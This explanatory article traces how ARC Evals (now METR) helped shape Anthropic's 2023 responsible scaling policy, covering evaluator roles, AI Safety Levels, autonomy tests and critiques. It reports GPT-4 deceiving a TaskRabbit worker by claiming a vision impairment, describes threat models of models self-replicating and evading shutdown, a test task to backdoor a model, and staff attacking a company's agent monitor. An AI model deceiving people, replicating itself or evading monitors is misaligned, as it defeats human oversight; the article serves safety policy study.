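# How evaluation organizations helped write AI companies' safety policies

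## What are capability-triggered safety policies, and who evaluates AI models?

In a capability-triggered safety policy, an AI company states in advance which abilities would make its models too dangerous for its present safeguards, and what it will do once those abilities appear. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, put the first such policy into effect in September 2023. It was advised by ARC Evals, a small nonprofit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. Other companies followed with similar policies, and a February 2025 list in METR's *Updates* includes Amazon, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. METR still tests models for some of these companies and publishes judgments on some of their claims about risk. It therefore helps check companies that follow rules it helped design, which raises the question of whether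 one organization can do both well.

The companies that write these policies are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Anthropic calls its policy a responsible scaling policy, or RSP, where "scaling" means making models more capable, either with more computing power in training or with better algorithms. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. "Frontier safety policy" covers all of them, and "RSP" by itself usually means Anthropic's.

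METR, then called ARC Evals, defined RSPs in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. An RSP specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures. It also specifies the conditions under which the developer would have to stop releasing models, or stop making them more capable, until those measures improve. Its central promise has the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop", which people in the field call an if-then commitment.

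These policies leave most common concerns about AI to other rules. Anthropic (2023) limited its first RSP to catastrophic risks, which it defined as large-scale devastation, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. This definition excludes misinformation, bias, threats to privacy, and harm from broad social changes in which AI plays an indirect part, although Anthropic called these important too. The company saw two main ways a catastrophe could happen. People might misuse a model, for instance to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Or a model might become able to spread and act on its own, against its designers' intentions, without anyone deliberately misusing it.

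### How a policy connects a test to a pause

In 2023, METR gave the example of biological weapons. Someone with enough training in biology could probably already build one. A language model might make that expertise widely available by guiding a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work.

A developer with a frontier safety policy runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could contribute to a catastrophe. An evaluation may start with multiple-choice questions, which are quick to run, and move on to harder tasks only if the model does well. The policy also sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer continues work as before.

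If the model reaches the capability threshold, the developer needs two kinds of protection. One stops users from getting dangerous help, through refusals, monitoring and limits on use. The other stops thieves from taking the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Security matters as much as refusals because a thief can run a stolen model without the company's monitoring. The thief can also train the model to stop refusing, which Anthropic thought would almost certainly cost less than one percent as much as the original training.

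The restrictions on a developer depend on which protection it lacks. In METR's example, a developer that could not prevent misuse would have to keep everyone from using the model, including its own staff. A developer that could not secure the weights would have to guard them as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough. A developer with both protections could continue, which METR thought worth allowing because the same knowledge of biology is likely to help medical research.

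A capability evaluation measures what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. Red-teaming is a separate test in which specialists attack the model with its safeguards on, to see whether they can still extract anything dangerous. A model that crosses the capability threshold can still be safe to release if these attacks fail.

These policies depend on the quality of the evaluations. Thorough evaluations take time, and a model may gain abilities while they are under way, so Anthropic set its tests to trigger somewhat below the level that worried it. It also conceded that nobody can establish the upper limit of what a model can do. For example, a model may refuse to answer in a test and still have the knowledge. METR also worried about tests that constantly raise false alarms, which are of little use, and in 2023 it did not assume that researchers would find measures that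 avoid both false alarms and missed dangers.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), describes a threshold in Anthropic's current policy that concerns the company's pace of research rather than the abilities of a single model. Anthropic can meet it if it observes or expects AI-assisted research to fit two years of ordinary progress into one. The company can therefore reach the threshold based on a forecast, before it has built any model that would cross it.

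A policy may also contain an escape clause, which lets the developer set its commitments aside, usually because a less careful competitor is pressing ahead. The developer normally writes the thresholds and decides whether a result counts as crossing them. METR therefore listed accountability as a fifth component, alongside limits, protections, evaluations and a planned response, so that outsiders could verify that a company was keeping its commitments and could criticize the policy itself.

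### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic arranged its thresholds and safeguards in numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It modeled them loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Strictly speaking, "ASL-3" names a set of safeguards, but people also speak of "an ASL-3 model", meaning one whose abilities call for them. In the 2023 version the levels were these:

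- ASL-1: models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess or a language model from 2018.
- ASL-2: models with early signs of dangerous abilities, for example one that gives information about bioweapons too unreliably to be of practical use. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level.
- ASL-3: models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of being able to replicate on their own.
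- ASL-4: not yet defined. Anthropic's early guess included models that had become the main source of national security risk in some field, or that could copy themselves and evade shutdown in the real world.

Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, ASL-3 and above described systems that nobody had built. Anthropic admitted it was "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below.

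The focus on AI's ability to replicate came from ARC Evals' own research. The group used the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) for an AI agent's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles without human help. It worried that criminals or hostile states might turn such agents into computer worms that could grow to millions of copies and might be impractical to shut down if they had even a few human supporters.

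### The evaluators and their four roles

ARC Evals began as the evaluation arm of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that the researcher Paul Christiano founded to work on making AI systems do what people intend. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI in 2022, led it. On September 19, 2023, the day Anthropic's policy took effect, ARC Evals announced that it would leave the center. On December 4 it became METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR is funded by donations and reports that it accepts no money from AI companies, though it does accept free use of their models.

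Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specializes in testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that opened in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models. It both partners with METR and funds it. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' safety policies from outside.

Discussions of these groups tend to call all of them "evaluators", which runs together four kinds of work.

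Helping to write a policy means advising a company on its commitments before it adopts them. ARC Evals, now called METR, did this for Anthropic, which thanked it for "substantial advice and collaboration". In 2023, ARC Evals reported that it was consulting with several parties on policies of this kind. METR now says it prototyped the approach that many developers later adopted.

Testing models means setting them tasks and reporting what they can do. ARC Evals was doing this before any RSP existed. METR's *Research* page still carries a March 2023 update on its evaluations of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4. The work has continued, sometimes before a model's release, as with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and sometimes after. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's results on models already on sale, and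 warned in the full title that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure". Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute are known chiefly as testers.

A reviewer of risk claims starts from the company's own argument. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to publish Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments of the danger from its own models. An outside body then reads the argument, usually with access to non-public material, and publishes its opinion. METR reviewed a pilot Anthropic report in October 2025 and has done several more reviews since. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Unlike an outside critic, a reviewer depends on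 the company. Anthropic had the right to black out non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Outside groups can grade a company's safety policy without its cooperation because they work from the published text. SaferAI does this, and the online explainer *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0* lists it as an independent rater of such policies. Other groups analyze the policies without scoring them, as the research group GovAI did in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. METR has compared the companies' policies to find what they have in common.

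Some of METR's recent work doesn't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. That autumn a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. They were testing a company's safeguards with the kind of inside access a reviewer gets.

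METR has advised on a policy, tested models and reviewed risk claims, and it has done all three for Anthropic. Auditors use the term "self-review threat" for the bias that can arise when reviewers judge work they helped produce. An outside grader such as SaferAI avoids that problem, but it sees only what the companies publish.

### The setting in 2023

The first policy followed a spring of public alarm about AI. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. Other researchers thought it was far too early to worry about such risks.

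The United States had no law requiring companies to test their models for catastrophic dangers, but on July 21 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They agreed to test models before release, including for the ability to self-replicate, and to protect the models' weights. Anthropic later noted that its ASL-2 safeguards for released models overlapped substantially with these commitments. The July commitments did not specify what a company would have to do if a test found something dangerous, and the if-then commitments of September were an attempt to do so. By then, METR noted, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, had also discussed responsible scaling.

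The main events from that year to late 2026 were:

- March 17, 2023: the Alignment Research Center reports on its evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude.
- July 21, 2023: the White House announces the voluntary commitments.
- September 19, 2023: Anthropic's first RSP takes effect, and ARC Evals announces its spin-out.
- December 4, 2023: ARC Evals becomes METR.
- February 24, 2026: Anthropic publishes version 3.0, a "comprehensive rewrite" that introduces Risk Reports and gives up the 2023 pause commitment.
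- November 5, 2026: METR publishes its review and its wider assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.
- November 10, 2026: Anthropic states in a stock-market filing, which Zinner quotes, that it has met its research-pace threshold, judging by the models it expects to build.
- November 30, 2026: Anthropic postpones pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*; Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports from the same announcement a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

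## What did ARC Evals contribute to Anthropic's first policy?

ARC Evals tested Anthropic's models before it advised the company on policy. In early 2023 it studied unreleased versions of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 to find out whether a model could replicate and keep itself running without human help.

The GPT-4 tests are better documented. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, then ARC Evals' parent, early access to several versions of the model. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the tasks), and they did not test the version that OpenAI released. They connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The versions they tested were ineffective at replicating.

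In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes explained how her team chose its tasks. The team imagined the easiest way an AI system might seize power, picked out the hardest steps, and turned them into tasks such as using a credit card to set up a server running a copy of the model. When the model failed, the testers asked whether a slightly better tool would have let it succeed, supplied the tool and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the web, so a person acted as its browser, carrying out the commands it typed. Sometimes a tester picked the best of several actions the model proposed, or corrected a made-up fact, to see whether the model would then succeed. In the best-known trial, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

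Barnes called some of these methods hacks that stood in for the fine-tuning her team could not do. The result is hard to interpret because human help made GPT-4 look more capable than it was, while the lack of fine-tuning may have hidden abilities. She reported that GPT-4 had extensive knowledge of how a phishing campaign works but took the steps in the wrong order, sending out the link before it had built the website.

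By August the group had a more systematic method. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents on GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks related to autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers, who included Barnes and Christiano, warned that a model trained with a hundred times more computing power would need further tests during training, because these results did not show that the next generation of models would be safe.

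None of this testing obliged a company to do anything. Barnes said in June that her group was still drafting the standards developers would use to judge when a model was too dangerous. ARC Evals wrote on its home page from that period that it might one day certify companies that met voluntary safety standards it had designed. So it already saw its role as writing rules as well as testing models, some months before Anthropic had a policy.

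### The five-part template

ARC Evals, now called METR, published its template for responsible scaling policies on September 26, 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect, so Anthropic cannot have worked from the published version. Anthropic described its commitments as in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were still developing, and it also mentioned government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. Anthropic and ARC Evals wrote their texts in the same months and were in contact with each other, so ideas may have passed in both directions.

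The template has five components, each with a question for the developer to answer. Anthropic's first policy, version 1.0, addresses all five.

| Component | What METR's template asks | What Anthropic's version 1.0 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which observations about dangerous capabilities would show that further scaling is unsafe, or might well be? | A definition of an ASL-3 model: one that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that shows early signs of replicating on its own |
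| Protections | Which protective measures does the developer need to contain catastrophic risks? | "Containment measures", mostly security, before training an ASL-3 model, and "deployment measures" before anyone uses it |
| Evaluation | How will the developer catch early warning signs promptly? | Tests at set intervals, during training as well as after it |
| Response | If capabilities pass the limits and protections cannot improve quickly, will the developer pause and treat the model with enough caution? | A pause in training, with different procedures for a false alarm, a near miss and an overshoot |
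| Accountability | How can others verify that the developer keeps its commitments, and criticize them? How does it avoid hasty or opaque changes? | Board approval for changes, a Responsible Scaling Officer, and quarterly reports to the board and an outside trust |

The outlines match closely, but any serious policy of this kind would need most of these parts, so the similarity alone is weak evidence that ARC Evals supplied them.

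The two texts differ most on accountability. ARC Evals wanted outsiders to be able to check a company's compliance and criticize its policy. Anthropic's main overseers were its own board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic promised to publish test results after release where possible, to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to let staff report violations anonymously by the time it reached ASL-3. In version 1.0, Anthropic ran the tests itself and mentioned external audits only in its sketch of ASL-4. In June, Barnes had described a stronger audit, in which the auditor would receive the underlying model and a budget to improve it before judging whether it was dangerous.

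METR illustrated the template with two dangerous capabilities, help with bioweapons and ARA. Restrictions on users do less good against ARA, because the danger lies partly in the model's own behavior. The developer would need very strong security to stop a thief, or potentially the model itself, from getting the weights off its computers. METR thought society might eventually be able to cope with replicating AI, perhaps because many capable AI systems would keep one another in check, but that this would require high confidence that those systems do what people intend. If ARA appeared before either kind of protection was ready, the developer could confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause development to study the risk, or both.

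METR went further for capabilities that could lead to human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so quickly create that danger. For these, it suggested that a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely, because adequate protection could require basic scientific advances whose timing nobody can predict. It offered all these examples as best guesses in an area of ongoing research.

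Anthropic split the ARA idea between two levels, with early signs in the laboratory at ASL-3 and replication in the real world at ASL-4. It did not expect an ASL-3 model to escape by itself, since such a model would probably fail to get past even simple security or to last long outside. Its ASL-3 security measures were therefore meant mainly to stop human thieves. Six weeks later, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023) defined ASL-3 only by misuse and introduced autonomy as a new concern at ASL-4. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was condensing a 22-page document for an audience of governments, and the written policy still defined ASL-3 by both misuse and early signs of ARA.

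### The autonomy threshold

ARC Evals' influence is clearest in the test for autonomy. Under version 1.0 of the policy, a model counted as showing early signs of self-replication if it reached a "50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks. Anthropic wrote that it had developed these evaluations in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, and an appendix explains how they work.

The appendix lists five tasks as examples and placeholders. Two involve capturing credentials or exploiting a flaw in a web service. In another, the model must write a program that spreads across a small test network of barely protected machines. In a fourth, it must retrain an open language model to behave badly in response to one particular question and normally otherwise. The last is an ordinary programming job on open-source software. Each task should take an expert in the relevant field, though not a world-class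 one, roughly two to eight hours. Anthropic planned to consult ARC Evals to make sure the difficulty was right.

Anthropic wanted to give the model every chance to succeed. Staff were to use the best methods they knew for drawing out its abilities, including training it in general computer use and training it not to refuse. They could spend about $1,000 on computing for each attempt, roughly the price of eight hours of an expert's time. They were not allowed to clarify the instructions, because the model had to work out some of the details. If the model failed, someone would read the transcripts to check whether a fixable flaw in the setup was the cause.

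A model can cross the "50% aggregate success rate" threshold while succeeding in only 6 percent of its attempts. It passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and it crosses the threshold if it passes at least half the tasks. With five tasks, three successes in fifty attempts could therefore be enough.

Anthropic chose the one-in-ten rule because it thought a developer could probably improve a model that succeeds a tenth of the time until it succeeds far more often. Weaker models can also pass under this rule. If the tries are independent and the model succeeds with probability *p* on each, it passes a task with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which is about 65 percent for a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time and about 40 percent for one that succeeds 5 percent of the time. A model with a 10 percent chance per try on all five tasks would pass three or more, and so set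 off the alarm, about 77 percent of the time.

The design was cautious on paper, but Anthropic expected the tasks to change substantially and had not yet carefully tested how long they would take human experts. Tasks that were too hard would have offset the cautious scoring.

The misuse tests were much vaguer. Anthropic planned to identify specific threats, work out which abilities would make them worse, and then design tests, but it said that experts disagreed at every stage. *Scaling AI Safely*, a review by the Federation of American Scientists, called the autonomy procedures "impressively detailed" and found the misuse procedures much less well defined. The most precisely specified tests were therefore in the area where Anthropic credits ARC Evals, which fits the idea that ARC Evals' earlier work did much to shape them. But the difference in detail may also be because Anthropic was holding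 back its first work on biological risks, and a programming exercise is easier to publish than a test of weapons knowledge.

### The safety buffer

A developer that tests a model only after training may find that it has already built something dangerous. To guard against this, Anthropic tested often and set a numerical margin between the capability level that would trigger its alarm and the dangerous level. It measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model if training methods had not improved. If a company uses twice as much computing power and its methods also become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic proposed to estimate effective compute from its models' capabilities, such as how well they predict text they have not seen.

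Version 1.0 of the policy required testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The alarm should then go off at 100. In the worst case, the model is tested at 99 units and does not set off the alarm. The next test comes no later than 396 units, four times that level, and the alarm goes off. Effective compute could still grow by about half before reaching 600, which gives staff time to run the tests while training continues.

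The margin covers only one missed alarm. If the test at 396 units wrongly shows that the model is safe, or if nobody runs it, the next one comes at 1,584 units, more than two and a half times the dangerous level. The quarterly tests make such an overshoot less likely. Amodei said at the summit that available computing power was growing eightfold a year. Fourfold growth takes eight months at that pace, so two quarterly tests would normally come first. The fourfold rule matters most for a single large training run, which can pass through several multiples within one quarter.

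A model tested partway through training has not yet had the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities, so it may do badly on tasks that the finished model could manage. Anthropic promised to fine-tune such models before testing them and relied on the buffer to cover any remaining underestimate of their abilities.

The arithmetic works only if the buffer is sixfold. Anthropic said it had "aimed" for that size, but version 1.0 contains no measurement of how much more compute a model that passes half of the autonomy tasks would need to reach the danger point. To set the buffer accurately, the company would have had to know in advance how quickly a model's abilities grow, which was one of the things the tests were meant to find out.

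ARC Evals had been asking for something like this. Barnes said in June that developers should scale up in reasonably small steps with a check at each one, rather than multiply training compute by a hundred in one go. Kinniment and colleagues gave the same warning in August. Under Anthropic's rule, a hundredfold increase would include checks at four, sixteen and sixty-four times the starting level. The published documents do not show who chose the numbers four and six.

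### What happens when the alarm goes off

If a model crossed a threshold and the safeguards for the next level were already in place, Anthropic would activate them and carry on training. If they were not, it would pause training and find out how dangerous the model was. Its next step depended on the answer:

- If the test had been too cautious, and the model was not close to the next level of risk, Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy before it resumed training.
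- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay on hold until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed into the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights at once. The chief executive and the head of security would then meet with others to decide whether to delete them, and the company would revise the policy so that the same thing did not happen again.
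- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks in its existing uses. It expected that the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

These steps turned the template's general question about a pause into a procedure. They also left Anthropic to make the most important judgment, whether an alarm was false. The only check on that judgment was that Anthropic first had to amend the policy, which required its board's approval after consultation with the trust.

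### Who is credited with what

The firmest evidence is what Anthropic acknowledged in the policy. Anthropic credited Christiano and ARC Evals with the framework whose spirit the policy followed, thanked ARC Evals for its advice on the commitments, and named both as consultants on the autonomy tests. It also reported working with the Alignment Research Center to test a model similar to Claude 2 for autonomous capabilities, and said the model was strictly below ASL-3. The policy links to the August report on ARA in three places, once to support that result.

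These acknowledgments are believable because Anthropic had no obvious reason to share credit for work it had done alone. But it did stand to gain from them, since naming a respected outside evaluator made a voluntary policy look more serious. The word "substantial" is also vague and could describe anything from a few long meetings to shared drafting.

Amodei told the summit that the Alignment Research Center had first suggested responsible scaling policies. This is strong testimony on the origin of the idea, because Anthropic could most easily have claimed it. He said that he had devised and proposed the AI Safety Levels himself and had written several drafts of the policy from scratch. He also said that he had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months, and that one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs. Amodei was urging other executives to get involved in the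 same way, so he had a reason to stress his own part, but the figures suggest that Anthropic did much of the writing. ARC Evals has given no comparable figure for its own work.

In its template, METR thanks Christiano for "much of the intellectual content and design" and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. METR developed and published the basic idea behind these policies, but at least part of the credit for it belongs to Christiano himself, so it is a little too simple to say that METR invented them.

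Karnofsky has since described a larger role for himself. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led work on the policy's 2026 rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the same day as the rewrite, he says that he collaborated with METR in 2023 to develop the basic idea and pitch it. METR's 2023 acknowledgment confirms that he was involved but mentions only framing and language. His account comes more than two years after the events, in an essay defending large changes to the original policy, and he says its description of the early goals is his own view, not METR's. The account is better evidence that a small group was taking the idea to companies than of what anyone told Anthropic.

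The Federation of American Scientists says that ARC Evals helped Anthropic write version 1.0, and cites METR's template as its source. In the template, as edited in October 2023, METR says only that it had been consulting with several parties on such policies. A footnote to that sentence cites an Anthropic blog post among other discussions of responsible scaling. The federation's conclusion is probably right, given what Anthropic itself acknowledged, but it adds no independent evidence.

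Several other features of the policy are linked to ARC Evals only by their resemblance to what it had already said in public. Barnes wanted evaluators to judge a model after spending a set budget on improving it, and Anthropic defined ASL-3 by what a model could do after extra training costing less than 1 percent of the original training. In her test for replication, she assumed that no human would try to stop the model, and so did Anthropic. She wanted a safety check before a company built a much larger model as well as before release, and Anthropic required its containment measures before training. She also suggested that developers predict their models' abilities and face more frequent tests if they guessed too low. Anthropic promised forecasts before each training run, but only for its own executives and board, with no penalty for a bad guess.

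If Amodei's three months ended when the policy came out, they began around June, when Barnes's interview appeared. The timing and the similarities make it plausible that these provisions came from ARC Evals, but a careful company worried about the same dangers might have written similar rules on its own, and Anthropic's researchers had also been studying dangerous capabilities.

Other outsiders also shaped the policy. Anthropic developed its security commitments in consultation with people working on a forthcoming report about protecting model weights from RAND, an American research institute. They included Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs. The ASL-3 commitments were meant to make theft unlikely for criminals and terrorists and expensive for states. Strong security is one of the main protections in METR's template, so ARC Evals may have argued for it, but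 the specific measures drew on other people's work. Anthropic also said it was consulting biosecurity experts on threats from biological weapons.

No published draft or correspondence shows who proposed which clause. The policy's version history has a single entry, "Initial version", and Anthropic thanked ARC Evals in general terms without saying which suggestions it accepted. Any advice it rejected may have left no trace. This gap in the record matters most for the parts of the policy that later drew criticism, such as the absence of an outside auditor or the exception for extreme emergencies. Outsiders can't tell whether ARC Evals argued for something stricter, agreed with Anthropic's wording or never discussed them.

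## Why did the evaluators propose conditional commitments?

The people who designed responsible scaling policies explained their strategy in public, mostly in essays and forum comments from September and October 2023. They thought companies might agree within months to stop under stated conditions. Several said they personally would have preferred something stricter.

### One rule for people who disagree

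METR wanted a policy that would appeal to two opposed groups. Some people thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted something like a moratorium. Others thought it was too early to worry about catastrophe, and that researchers had to keep building more advanced systems to understand the threats. METR argued that both groups should support if-then commitments.

People can support the same conditional promise even if they disagree about how soon AI models will reach a capability threshold. A skeptic might give the next model a 2 percent chance of reaching it, while a worried colleague gives it 60 percent. The skeptic expects the promise to require little beyond testing, and the colleague expects it to bring a pause soon. Both can support it if they trust the tests and accept the threshold.

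Another reason companies might agree, Evan Hubinger (2023) argued in *RSPs are pauses done right*, is that the strictest conditions apply only to future, more powerful models, and companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones. Hubinger disclosed at the top of the essay that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy.

METR also wanted the world to get practice with safety policies before regulation arrived. Regulators would have to decide which tests to require, how often companies should run them, and which safeguards each danger called for, and companies could try out answers more quickly. METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outside groups would then compare and criticize the policies while the companies learned from carrying them out. METR expected outsiders to seek higher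 standards than the companies had set. Governments could later draw on tested practices and hire the people who had run them.

METR acknowledged that the policies could increase the danger if careful companies slowed down and careless ones did not. It therefore suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue scaling if it judged the risk from its competitors unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits that applied to every developer.

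### What the proponents would have preferred

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) supported voluntary policies but thought the safest course in an ideal world was to pause immediately. He thought a company could defensibly continue because the current risk was fairly low, as long as it had a good plan for noticing and responding to an increase. He thought a lasting global pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce the risk further, but it would be costly and politically difficult, and he did not want it to be the only option. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, because development might move to countries with laxer rules, and companies could use the chips that accumulated during the pause to catch up quickly afterward.

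Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. One commenter under the essay called this "wild", thinking that the outcome depended mostly on how hard it is to make AI systems do what people intend, and that even good policies would probably bring a pause of only a few years. Christiano replied that his figure assumed international regulation, and that good policies would force a much longer pause if the problem proved very hard. He said voluntary policies such as Anthropic's only "meaningfully reduce risk", so the tenfold estimate does not apply to them. Even after a tenfold cut, he thought it fair to complain that a company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction was not "responsible".

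In the same discussion he said that he saw a small but non-negligible risk even before Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold. He would have voted for a lower threshold, or for stricter protections on any system bigger than LLaMA, a language model Meta had released that year. But he wrote that neither he nor Anthropic was "the median voter or decision-maker", so he would state his view and then look for a compromise.

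Barnes commented beneath the essay that she agreed with almost all of it. She accepted that a single company or country could defend continuing, but she did not think it was sensible for the world as a whole. She thought there was perhaps a one in a thousand chance that better tools and fine-tuning could overcome the main limits of existing AI agents, so if she ran the world, she would not be scaling up current systems or releasing their weights.

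She also said in her comment that her group had helped draft Anthropic's method for drawing out a model's abilities, including the one-in-ten rule and the $1,000 computing budget. This account from the other side of the collaboration supports the credit Anthropic gave ARC Evals for the autonomy tests.

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, went further than either of them. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, governments would enforce a global pause on improving general AI capabilities and on building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades or more paused, or moving forward in small steps with pauses between them. Karnofsky worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy at the time. He was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

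He nevertheless spent months helping to get RSPs adopted, because he saw little chance of a broad coalition for the pause he wanted. Agreement that a pause would be right under some conditions seemed achievable, and people could revise the conditions later. He also worried that a badly designed pause might do harm. A temporary ban on large training runs that did not restrict hardware and algorithms might end in a sudden burst of progress. But he thought a US law halting training runs at about the size of the best models at the time would probably be good, even if it was not enforced internationally at first.

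Christiano, Barnes and Karnofsky all asked companies for less than they thought the danger justified, and relied on governments to require the rest. Christiano thought the public should demand more safety than developers would choose. Karnofsky wrote that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than what companies imposed on themselves.

### The critics of 2023

Simeon Campos, who had been working on AI standards in European and international bodies, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the evaluators had left out the most important step. In other dangerous industries, he wrote, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable and then shows that its activity stays below that level. For example, the US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs whose cores would be damaged no more than once in 10,000 years.

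RSPs set thresholds for what a model can do but give no probability of harm. Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, and Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. He also questioned a bioweapons threshold that ARC Evals had proposed, under which a model is too dangerous if it makes most people with a life sciences degree as effective as specialists with PhDs. He asked whether it would be acceptable if only 10 percent of those people gained the ability.

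Campos's alternative would have been more demanding and would have made it easier to tell when a company had broken a commitment. But nobody had good failure data for AI systems in 2023. Campos answered that nuclear engineers had faced the same problem in the 1970s and had improved their estimates with practice. He asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and several gave answers above 1 percent. This was an informal poll of people he knew, so it is weak evidence for the number, but it does show how widely readers could differ over a word like "unlikely".

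Campos called the escape clause a "white knight clause" and thought it nullified the commitments, because every company believes it is one of the good ones. He noted that Anthropic had included only a weakened version, and he was more concerned that ARC Evals offered the clause as an option at all. In a 2023 article for OMFIF, a central banking think tank, Akash Wasil gave the example of a company that needs two years to learn how to control its system while a rival is two months behind. He thought the company would feel pressure to break its policy, and that ARC Evals and Anthropic had not made this limitation clear enough.

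Another objection concerned dangers that nobody thinks to test for. The comment *Making safety commitments conditional on risks is nice*, a response to ARC Evals' post, pointed out that a company can only react to the risks it notices. With existing knowledge, evaluations could show that a model was dangerous but not that it was safe. When a reader put a similar point to Christiano, he accepted that unknown dangers were a valid concern but did not think that raising them would persuade governments or companies to act. He wrote that critics could at least argue with a concrete policy, whereas a company that merely promised to be safe was much harder to scrutinize.

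Many critics disliked the name "responsible scaling policy." In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, discussed the policies with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Habryka thought the name implied that companies could scale responsibly and would normally keep scaling. He suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments" and wanted companies to state when they would stop and when they would resume. Greenblatt agreed that this was a better term, although it left out the safeguards that determine whether a pause is necessary. Christiano conceded that the original name might be wrong if it gave people a false sense of security.

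Habryka's deeper worry was that a policy cannot easily be both an honest forecast of what a company will do and a binding promise. If outsiders treat every change as a betrayal, the company has a reason to promise little. He thought this explained why Anthropic had put off its most important decisions, those about ASL-4. Greenblatt thought there was about a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would work out ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, assuming no model reached ASL-3 in that time. Habryka roughly agreed, but he was troubled by the 40 percent chance that the policy would quiet Anthropic's critics and then achieve nothing. He said AI companies already employed most people working on AI safety, and he expected independent critics to have less and less influence.

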